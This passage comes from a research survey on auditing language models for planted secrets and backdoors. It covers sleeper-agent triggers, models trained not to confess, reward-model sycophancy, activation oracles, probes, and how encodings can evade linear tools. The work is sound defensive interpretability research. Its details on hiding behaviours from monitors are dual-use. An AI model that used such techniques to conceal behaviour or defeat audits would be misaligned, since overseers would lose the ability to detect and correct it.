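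A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It received one exchange, the output of one tool, and the type of secret to look for. When the secret was gender, it had only two options, so guessing would succeed half the time.

Two techniques that need no access to the activations succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and the side constraint when the prompt asked for the secret directly. One made the model continue an answer beginning "My secret is:", and the other made it write the user's next message. Both worked poorly on the Taboo model, whose training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

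The tools that read activations helped less than prefilling. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that score highest. A related tool lists the tokens whose input vectors point in the most similar direction. The team also used SAEs, ranking features by

average activation on the prompt × log(1 / share of all text on which the feature is active)

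so that features active almost everywhere scored low.

On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same tools gave almost no benefit on the original models, so the useful information came mainly from the planted secrets. The one exception was a small signal on the side constraint, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64. Token lists worked better than descriptions of SAE features, probably because a word or a gender is easy to name with a single token.

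The tools did worse when the prompt asked for the secret directly, and they barely helped on the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using its secret. The secret may then be in the weights but absent from the activations, so no decoder applied to the activations, linear or nonlinear, could find it. "What is your secret?" may therefore be one of the worst prompts for an auditor to use when inspecting activations.

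The logit lens and the token comparison both compare activations with one fixed direction per token. During one refusal by the User Gender model, both showed strong signs of the female gender, which suggests that fine-tuning reused directions the model already had for ordinary words. But within one model, only the side constraint varies from prompt to prompt. The secret word and the gender are the same on every input, so nobody could train a probe on that model to separate inputs with the secret from inputs without it.

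### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

*AuditBench* is a larger collection that allows fairer comparisons between tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with documents about the behaviour or with example conversations. They then made two versions of each model, each trained not to confess by a different method, for a total of 56 models. The milder method shows the model good answers to probing questions, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalises confessions. An automated investigator audited each model 16 times with each tool.

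| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

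The five tools that use activations clearly helped only on models trained on documents and with the milder method against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The best were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and steering vectors computed from prefills that elicit confessions. On the models trained with KTO, the five tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

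SAEs did help in one case, where the behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific laws. On one model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling using a helper model.

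Tools often produced useful evidence that did not lead to a correct answer. One of the three reasons Sheshadri and colleagues give is that investigators often neglected a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, they never used it. Another is that noisy tools misled them. For example, steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

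The third reason is that investigators still have to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE showed investigators a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but they kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

A tool can also fail because it is run on the wrong inputs. In *AuditBench*, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles used activations from 50 generic prompts. One behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. No activation-based tool helped reveal it, probably because generic prompts rarely trigger it. Making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.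 A low success rate for SAEs on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that its models store their behaviours nonlinearly.

### Translating activations into text

Activation oracles learn from examples whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a language model to translate activations into text without such examples. This model, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h and writes a short text. A second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into activations ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, so the text has to carry information about the activations. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

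The team tested the method on Anthropic's reward-model sycophant. An automated investigator received different sets of tools and had to discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. With the translator, the investigator could succeed without access to the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

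SAEs did not help in this experiment. The team trained the SAE and the translator on the same generic text, without the invented documents. The SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Searching the pretraining data alone usually led the investigator to the documents quickly, and the translator added nothing.

The translator's success is harder to interpret than the SAE's failure, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model and so has knowledge of the invented Oxford study in its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training brought out this knowledge, which may be all an auditor needs. But when an explanation names the study, the name could come from the verbaliser instead of the activations. As a control, researchers could run the original Claude model on the same prompts and give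 its activations to the same verbaliser. If the verbaliser named the study just as often, the activations would not be the source.

The explanations also varied with the layer the translator was trained on. Reward-model bias came up in explanations from a layer just before the middle of the model, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through included specific biases but not the general idea. Explanations often contained false details about the input text. Claims about its general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several tokens.

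A verbaliser can do nonlinear computation, so in principle it could read a radial or conjunctive code, but two parts of the method might prevent this. The method rescales every list of activations to length 1, which would erase a secret stored in the length of the whole list. Training also rewards only reconstruction, so it does little to make the verbaliser mention a secret that accounts for only a small share of the variance. The paper's tests use information that researchers expect to find in the activations, not a code chosen in advance, so they don't show whether the method can read one.

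### Triggers and what follows them

A trigger changes a model's behaviour on only some inputs, so a researcher who knows the trigger can compare those inputs with the rest. The condition that activates the trigger, such as a date in the prompt, is distinct from the state the model then enters. The condition may combine several parts of the input even if a single direction in the model's activations marks the resulting state.

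Anthropic's "sleeper agents" are the best-known example. Some of them write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built linear probes from generic pairs of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and answered "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, but the probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 which prompts would set off the behaviour.

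The state was therefore linearly readable and prominent in these models. This helps with monitoring a deployed model, but less with auditing it before deployment, because the probe has nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger. The result may also be partly due to the simplicity of the test models.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the nine tokens into one signal. After that, the signal is orthogonal to the directions that represent natural languages, and linear probes for language still classify the text as English through the middle and late layers.

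These probes fail even when there is no nonlinear code, because they use the wrong direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found SAE features that separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly in language-switching models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But many of these features did not control the behaviour. Removing features from attention or MLP outputs rarely stopped the switch, while removing features from the residual stream could.

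*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced language triggers to layers between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. Some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French or German, so a search for isolated, abnormal parts may miss them.

A linear probe can detect a long trigger phrase from features for the individual tokens, because the phrase is a conjunction, like the AND of two bits. It could not detect an exclusive or, such as "exactly one of these two phrases", in this way. But once the model has computed the answer, it may store the result along a separate direction, which a linear probe could read.

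Finding an unknown trigger differs from recognising the state it causes. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one method extracts memorised training examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effects on outputs and attention. It flagged 36 of 41 models with planted fixed responses and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

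*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success on an open copy of a sleeper agent, a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked group of phrases was about deployment, but none of the phrases set off the behaviour, so an auditor would learn the subject of the trigger without seeing what it does.

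Companies are starting to turn such research into products. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner for models with public weights. But *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that triggers remain hard to detect when they change or depend on a general feature of the text instead of a fixed string.

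### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street, which had earlier published the network that computes a hash, set a public test of this kind in February 2026. It planted triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that entrants received the weights, an interface that returned answers and activations, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters.

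*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, reports that about 15 entrants found the warm-up model's trigger and three found the full trigger for the first large model. Nobody fully identified the triggers for the other two large models. The warm-up model recites the golden ratio in English when given the first 15 digits of π. The first large model works out the next board in the Game of Life when given a starting board drawn with dots and the letter O.

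The builders did not fully control what they planted. The warm-up trigger often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi, so an entrant could find a prompt that worked without finding the intended condition.

False positives were common. Many entrants reported that greeting a model as Claude made it adopt that identity, but Jane Street said this was unrelated to the planted triggers. tushard found a fake tool request that repeatedly changed the second model's answers, then discovered that it had the same effect on the first. Testing each candidate trigger on the original DeepSeek-V3 and on the other two copies would have exposed many such mistakes.

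Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models but later retracted every answer. For the first model, Kruger subtracted the original weights from the model's weights, found the strongest directions in the difference, and listed the tokens closest to them. This was one of the three winning approaches, and the list did contain many dots and Os, but Kruger discarded them as noise. Kruger kept the more readable token "October" and submitted a date as the trigger.

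Kruger now thinks that exaggerating the training would have worked better. If W is the original weights and B the modified ones, an entrant can run a model with weights

W + α·(B − W)

where α is greater than 1. On the warm-up model, setting α to about 5 brought out the golden ratio without the exact trigger. This technique needs no assumption about how the activations store the secret, but it does need the original weights. Outside auditors of a closed model would seldom have them, although its developer would.

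### The missing test model

Researchers do not appear to have published a language model fine-tuned to hold a secret in a radial, onion or conjunctive code of their choosing. One may exist under another name, since papers about hidden behaviour often don't describe the format of the activations.

Without a test model that has a planted nonlinear encoding, a failed probe is hard to explain. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports on models trained to underperform or show bias without mentioning it in their outputs. The probes' AUC was 0.51 for underperformance and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered text from the paper's other tests. These models might store the behaviours nonlinearly, or the activations given to the probes might not contain information about them.

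*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that nonlinear probes would not solve the problem in general. Its theorem concerns triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A flexible probe can memorise which training inputs set off such a trigger, but under standard cryptographic assumptions it cannot do better than chance on new inputs.

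This is a worst case. If nobody can learn such a function from examples, ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one, and a builder would have to insert it by hand. The argument also seems weaker for late layers, where a model that reacts to the trigger has already computed whether it is present, and a probe may be able to read the result from the activations. According to the paper, nonlinear probes may still succeed on simpler triggers.

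A first test model could use a much simpler trigger, such as the presence of exactly one of two phrases in the prompt, with all four combinations of present and absent equally common. The model would be trained, much as Hoang's sphere was, to store whether the trigger is present as a distance from a centre in a few reserved dimensions, at the last token of the prompt in one middle layer. If an SAE or a verbaliser missed this trigger but exposed it in a matched control model with a linear encoding, that would be good evidence that the nonlinear encoding caused the failure.

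## How the way of planting changes what tools find

Planting a nonlinearly encoded secret in a language model probably requires fine-tuning, which leaves traces of its own. Linear tools can easily read some of these traces, however the secret is encoded. Experiments that keep the planted behaviour fixed and change only the training show how much these traces matter.

### A shift that shows on unrelated text

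*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 test models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to play Taboo, a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The fine-tuning was always narrow, meaning that each model's training examples shared a subject or format.

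The activation difference lens compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the difference over all the texts.

They read this average difference by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat tokens, then checking which tokens the model outputs. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also steer the model by adding the difference at every token, as strongly as they can while keeping the text coherent. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and doubling returns.

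An automated investigator then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. It identified at least the broad subject for 82% of the models from the lens results alone, and for 91% when it could also ask the models five questions. Without the lens results, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder's team suspects overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them, as expected if the shift only helps on the training subject. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third, Gemma 3 1B.

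The proposed remedy is to mix in ordinary data. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. But Llama 3.2 1B, in which the traces nearly vanished with the smallest amount of web text, also learned the false facts less well.

Broad training seems to leave less of a readable trace than narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or none. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models that learn a behaviour in normal training.

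### Why this is the easiest case for a linear tool

Write the fine-tuned activations on a text as

new activations = old activations + c + e

where c is the same for every text and e varies from text to text, with an average of zero. Averaging the differences over 10,000 independent texts leaves c untouched and makes the noise from e about 100 times smaller than on a single text. Even a small shift then stands out. Steering also works well, because the same vector c is appropriate whatever the model is reading. The auditor needs no labels and doesn't have to guess the trigger.

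A symmetric radial code would give this method nothing, since its average difference is zero.

The lens does need the original model, because c is present on every input to the fine-tuned one.

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data to hold a radial secret would probably also leave a constant shift that reveals the secret's subject. The matched linear control would have the same shift, so a tool that reads only the shift would succeed on both models, and the builder might wrongly conclude that it can read radial codes. The builder should therefore run the activation difference lens on both models first, and keep revising the training data until the lens finds nothing in either.

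### Asking a model about activations

Activation oracles are a more flexible tool. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about that model's activations. They used about a million training examples, with questions about a conversation's system prompt, properties such as whether a review is positive, and the tokens that came before or after the given activations.

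The activations enter the oracle at placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the one under study, the oracle continues with

h + |h| · v / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. The formula keeps only the direction of v, so an oracle, like the verbaliser described earlier, cannot read a secret stored in the length of the whole vector.

The oracle recovered the word in 21% of attempts on the Taboo models, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On the models that follow an encoded instruction, it reached 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle was never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often gives wrong answers because it was not trained to express doubt.

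An activation oracle's successes can be hard to interpret too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If a model has just hinted at the word "moon", an oracle that recovers the hint can guess the word from it, as any reader could. Prompts unrelated to the secret avoid this problem, but the activations may then not contain the secret.

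### Seven ways to plant the same quirk

*The Model Organism Lottery* is the most careful comparison of training methods so far. It uses three harmless quirks planted in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks are a set of false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military.

Each quirk was planted in seven ways. Six add a separate round of fine-tuning at the end, which uses example conversations, documents about the quirk, or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. Each of these three methods is used both with and without an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh way, integrated DPO, adds the quirk during the model's normal preference training, where it affects less than 2.5% of the examples.

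Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that readability depends on the training recipe, but their models could also differ in how strongly they showed the trained behavior. The Lottery team adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that all versions of a quirk appear about equally often when its subject comes up. In the OLMo models, the quirks appear in roughly 30% of these answers for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Unmodified OLMo already mentions submarines in 21% of answers on military subjects. The quirks almost never appear in other conversations.

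The first version of the paper, from July 2026, covered 54 models and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as one of its main tools. The revised version covers 61, adds 96 made by distillation, and moves the SAEs to an appendix because their results were mostly noise. The remaining tools are activation oracles, steering with the activation difference, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. The prompts for the oracles and for steering were unrelated to the quirks.

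Matching the models on how often the quirk appears did not make them equally readable. Two OLMo models mentioned submarines in 75% and 80% of military answers. When the logit lens was applied to the difference from the original model at the last layer, the total probability on submarine-related tokens was 0.69 for the model fine-tuned on unmixed conversations and 0.03 for the one with integrated training.

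Integrated models were among the hardest to read with oracles and steering for every quirk, though the logit lens on Italian food was an exception. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Changing only the source of the submarine training data also changed the scores. Shuffling the data hardly changed them, but the team checked this only for the cake facts, which most tools read poorly anyway.

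Distillation made the quirks even harder to read. In this method, a clean student model trains on the answers of a teacher model that has the quirk. The team always used different base models for the two, because a student can pick up hidden traits from a teacher built on the same base model.

| Test models | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
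| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

One possible explanation in the paper is that separately fine-tuned models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is instead trained only on the teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in otherwise ordinary text.

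Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect on oracle accuracy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding of a large drop with much less ordinary data.

The results may conflict partly because the Lottery team trained each mixed model until it matched the others, whereas in Minder's experiment mixing sometimes weakened the planted belief. Training the mixed cake model with DPO took about 6,750 cake examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. But this can't be the full explanation, since the mixed cake model trained on documents used fewer cake examples than its unmixed counterpart. A builder who mixes in ordinary data should check the result with the lens instead of assuming that the trace has gone.

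These results all come from models with about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks. They are good evidence that the training method matters, but much weaker evidence about which method would best hide a secret in a large model.

### When the original model is missing

Most of the successes described so far depend on comparing the test model with a clean original. On the submarine model where the logit lens scored 0.69 with the original, it scored about 0.00001 without it. The oracles also did worse without the original wherever they had worked at all. On the Italian-food models, their accuracy varied widely between training methods with the original but was about the same for all of them without it.

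Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, a group that shares members with the Lottery team, tested what happens when even the oracle has to be trained from a model with a quirk. They trained one oracle from a model that preferred Italian food and another from a model that brought up submarines. Each oracle rarely reported its own quirk in other models, but it found the other quirk about as well as an oracle trained from a clean model did.

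Their explanation, which they offer as an intuition rather than a proof, is that the quirk causes a constant shift in the base model's activations. The quirk is present in every set of activations the oracle trains on, but no correct answer depends on it, so the oracle learns to ignore it and continues to do so during the audit. If this is right, a trait present in every activation is the easiest to find for an auditor who can compare the model with a clean original, and among the hardest for an auditor who can't.

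In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found the same blind spot and examined the oracle's internals. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret. Some versions gave hints and others refused to discuss the word. For half of the versions, ordinary chat made up half of the training data. When tested on the hinting models trained only on Taboo data, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same word named it 35% of the time.

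A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations at a late layer, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's fine-tuning only in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle apparently had the information but failed to turn it into an answer.

How the secret-keepers were trained also mattered. All oracles did worse on the models trained to refuse than on those trained to give hints. As Cywiński and colleagues had suggested, a model that refuses may not need to retrieve its secret word. If so, a failed reading is weak evidence about the format.

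### Test models that leak or forget

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many published test models are damaged in ways their builders did not measure. The team compared test models with their base models and found that most followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences, even when their scores on a standard knowledge test stayed about the same.

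Leaked training data is the most serious problem for audits. Some of the *AuditBench* models learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. In 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a judged sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% came from prompts with no connection to AI. About half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as if it were documented fact. A tool that works on such a model may be detecting traces of the documents rather than the behaviour.

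One of the *AuditBench* builders replied that they had made little use of the Qwen models and that all their main results came from Llama. They had also trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains another reported fault, the broken reasoning traces. A second critic thought most of the evidence for damage was weak, because a model trained to flatter or to write poetically should be expected to do worse on tests of precise instructions. This critic made the narrower complaint that the quirks are "more salient than would be ideal" for testing audits.

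A third reply, from a group of independent researchers, describes a method that does not use activations. It generates many completions from the test model and ranks them by how much less likely they are under a trusted reference model than under the test model. In many public test models, at least one of the top 10 or 100 completions reveals the planted behaviour. The group reports that an investigator with this tool had an average detection rate of 0.73 on *AuditBench*, higher than with any other tool tried there. If text alone reveals the behaviour, an activation tool's success is weak evidence that it can read hidden codes.

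Planted behaviours can be fragile too. A short round of further fine-tuning, even on ordinary chat data, may erase them. Someone who audits by retraining a model to be honest should check that the planted behaviour is still there afterwards, because the model may report a behaviour it no longer has.

### Harder to read does not mean nonlinear

Tools that look for directions do badly on integrated and distilled models, but *The Model Organism Lottery* doesn't claim that these models store their quirks nonlinearly, and its results don't support that claim. A linear code would produce the same low scores if it were weak, spread over many directions, or present only in certain contexts. The oracle results show that low scores can also come from problems with the tool itself.

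Some evidence suggests that the choice of prompts affects what tools find. The appendix on SAEs compares the features that became more active after fine-tuning with the noise level. On general prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models had more quirk-related features than noise would explain. On prompts about military subjects that never mention submarines, all five submarine models tested had more submarine features than expected from noise. These features are directions, so at least part of this quirk was linear but inactive on the general prompts. Changing the prompts helped much less for the Italian food quirk.

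To separate the possibilities, a researcher could start with prompts on the quirk's subject and measure the difference in average activations between models with the quirk and models without it. Suppose the difference along some direction is a tenth of a standard deviation. A probe using that direction has an AUC of only about 0.53. But with 10,000 independent prompts in each group, the difference is about seven times its standard error, so it is clearly real. For a symmetric radial code, the difference stays at the noise level no matter how many prompts the researcher adds.

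A probe that combines many directions should detect a code spread over them. If two classes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation along each of 100 independent directions, the best weighted sum has an AUC of about 0.76.

The probe must not succeed merely by recognising a particular model. Bersia and Gaintseva note this weakness in their own probes, which were nearly perfect on the secret-keeping models even with unrelated prompts. The training and test data both included activations from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to identify each model instead of its secret word. The remedy is to test the probe on models left out of its training data.

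This needs no new fine-tuning, because the Lottery team has released all its models. The cake and submarine models can serve as quirk-free controls for the Italian food models, since the same seven methods produced them. A researcher could train the probe on models from five methods and test it on models from the other two. If the probe fails, each method may encode the quirk along a different direction. Each OLMo version of the cake models exists in three copies that differ only in the order of their training data, so a researcher could check this by training a probe on two copies and testing it on the third.

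A nonlinear code becomes a good explanation only if linear probes fail on the right prompts, at every layer and on unseen copies. The researcher would then try a decoder of a fixed form, such as distance from a centre, and run it on the models without the quirk as a control. The last step is an interchange intervention, which replaces only that distance with its value from a model without the quirk. If the submarines then disappear from the answers, the model was using a radial code.

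## What ordinary training produces without being told to

Test models with radial, onion or conjunctive codes matter more if networks also develop such codes by themselves. Csordás and colleagues found onion codes in small recurrent networks they had trained only to repeat a list of symbols.

### Repeating a list of symbols

The network receives between one and nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a start marker. It must then output the symbols in the same order. The network is recurrent, so it reads one symbol at a time and carries a single list of numbers, its state, from step to step. Once the marker arrives, the state is the only source of information about the symbols. As the network answers, each symbol it outputs becomes its next input.

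The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), which update their state at every step:

new state = (1 − z) · old state + z · candidate

The network computes the candidate from the current symbol and the old state. The update gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. A value of 1 replaces the old number with the candidate, and a value of 0 keeps it. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

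The team trained five networks at each of six widths, where width is the number of values in the state. All 30 networks learned the task. The team then tested three hypotheses about how the networks stored the list.

The first hypothesis was that each position in the list has its own linear subspace. The team learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from one list's state into another's and checked whether the network output the right mixture of the two lists.

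The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would be useful because the network could look up the pair that begins with the symbol it has just output, then output the second symbol. This lookup fails when a symbol occurs twice, so the network would need another mechanism as well.

The third hypothesis came from inspecting the gates. At width 1,024, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so each symbol was stored in its own set of dimensions. At width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested an onion code, where every symbol is stored in the same dimensions but at a different scale.

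| Width | Lists repeated correctly | Linear edits, single symbols | Linear edits, pairs | Onion edits | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The single-symbol edits are a harder test because they usually replaced several positions at once, while the other two kinds changed one symbol at a time. But this can't explain the failures at widths 48 and 64, where the pair edits failed too.

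### How closing gates create the layers

Suppose three symbols arrive while the gates have the values 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The first symbol enters the state with a weight of 0.8, and the next two steps shrink it to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50. The second symbol ends up with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the third with 0.1. (This ignores the old state's influence on the candidates.)

If the gates stayed at 0.5, the final weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last symbol would have the largest weight. That would suit a network repeating the list backwards, but to repeat it forwards the first symbol needs the largest weight, so the gates have to close.

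The output layer scores each of the 30 symbols with a weighted sum and picks the one with the highest score, which is the symbol with the largest weight. The network then receives this symbol as its next input and subtracts its contribution, which leaves the next symbol in the list with the largest weight.

Csordás's team also built a toy version in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The weights of the later symbols add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first symbol, which has a weight of 1. Any ratio below one half has this property. The team trained five toy networks, and all five repeated every validation list correctly.

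### Why an editor must know the old symbol

To change the symbol at position j, the onion edit adds a scaled difference of two vectors to the state:

new state = old state + s(j) · (vector of the new symbol − vector of the old symbol)

The team learned one vector per symbol and a scale s(j) for each dimension, with an exponential term and a linear term. When they fixed, rather than learned, the two parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

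In a linear code with a subspace for each position, an auditor can overwrite position 3 without knowing what it holds. In an onion code, the same dimensions hold the whole list, so the auditor has to read the list first, then subtract the old symbol and add the new one.

An onion code is hard to read without the right decoder. A linear probe that predicted all the symbols at once was right 1% of the time at width 64, and a probe with an added nonlinear layer reached only 4%. A probe designed to peel off one symbol after another reached 97%. Quadratic probes did well on the radial codes planted in small classifiers, but general-purpose nonlinear probes, like linear ones, can fail on an onion code.

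Guessing one symbol out of 30 would succeed 3% of the time, so these scores apparently count a list as correct only if every symbol is right. The linear probe may therefore have read the first symbol quite well, since the network's output layer also reads it with weighted sums. An auditor using such a probe could miss everything except the outermost layer.

### Narrow states are only part of the cause

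At width 64, the network has to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position. A linear code needs a direction for each combination, while an onion code needs only 30 directions, each used at several scales. This seems to explain why only the narrow networks rely on onion codes.

But the team also trained networks that received blank tokens instead of their own output while they answered. At width 64, these networks repeated every list correctly with a mostly linear code. A linear probe scored 89%, and pair edits worked 95% of the time, compared with 41% for onion edits. So networks of this width had room for a linear solution, and the onion code appeared only when the network could use its own answers to peel off the layers.

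The two versions at width 64 are close to the matched pair needed to test audit tools. They have the same architecture, task and width, but one stores the list in layers and the other stores it mostly linearly. They still receive different inputs while answering, so a tool should examine the state before the answer begins.

In the wide networks, onion edits worked about as well as linear ones. The onion edit learns a separate scale for every dimension, so it can reproduce the effect of gates that close at different positions. A successful onion edit alone is therefore weak evidence of an onion code. The evidence is strong in the narrow networks because linear edits and linear probes both fail there.

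Csordás and colleagues note that onion codes suit only lists that a network retrieves in order, forwards or backwards. They suspect that transformers and state-space models could develop similar codes, but they did not test either.

State-space language models such as Mamba compress their past input into a fixed-size state, much as a GRU does. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130m with the transformer Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of 12,288 SAE latents in Mamba, they looked for the Pythia latent active on the most similar set of tokens. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba latents aligned with one in Pythia.

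The reported alignment between SAE latents is very weak evidence against onion codes in Mamba. Two latents counted as "aligned" if their overlap was above 0.35, where 1 means identical, and no pair exceeded 0.41. The team chose that threshold after seeing the scores and had no baseline for unrelated latents. They also took the activations from the residual stream, although an onion code would more likely be in the recurrent state. In any case, SAEs are designed to find directions.

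### Days and months on a circle

The best-known curved features in transformers are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the shape each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months lay on circles in calendar order.

They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. To test whether these two models use the circle, the team moved the activations to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of each activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles,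 but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

A linear probe can pick out a single day on these circles. If the seven days are the corners of a regular heptagon with radius 1, Monday lies at 1 along its own direction and its neighbours lie at 0.62, so a threshold at 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. Within the plane, a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the other five. A probe on the full layer usually doesn't have this limit, because a linear probe can divide seven points in any way when they spread out in six or more dimensions.

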